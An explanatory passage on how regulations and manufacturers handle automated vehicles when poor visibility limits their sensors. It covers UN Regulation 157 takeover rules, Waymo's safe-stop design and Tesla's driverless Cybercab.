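International rules already require more than an alert when the driver is allowed to look away. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver stays available to take over. The system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, returning control to the driver or refusing to start.

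If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It then slows down with its hazard lights on and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 24 metres per second, a car covers 240 metres in 10 seconds, four times the visible distance in the example. The rule can work only if the system drives safely during that time, so it has to match its speed to the visibility before it requests a takeover.

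Regulation No. 157 does not apply to FSD (Supervised), because Tesla requires the driver to supervise at all times. For vehicles without a driver, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the vehicle to reach a safe state on its own when it can no longer continue. Neither regulation applies in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

Waymo runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and laser scanners. The *Waymo Safety Report* (2021) says the system is designed to detect faults and changes in the environment that would affect safe driving, and then to pull over or come to a safe stop. The response depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the problem. Different sensors can also compensate for one another in some conditions, as they did in the VG-SAF tests. Waymo's report describes the design but doesn't show how reliably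 the cars recognise fog or how often they stop in a dangerous place.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA has opened an audit of how Tesla certified the car under the federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla's guide for emergency services lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. NHTSA's findings about FSD don't establish that the Cybercab has the same weakness. But a passenger without a steering wheel or brake pedal can't take over after an alert, so the car has to recognise poor visibility, choose a safe speed and find a place to stop by itself.
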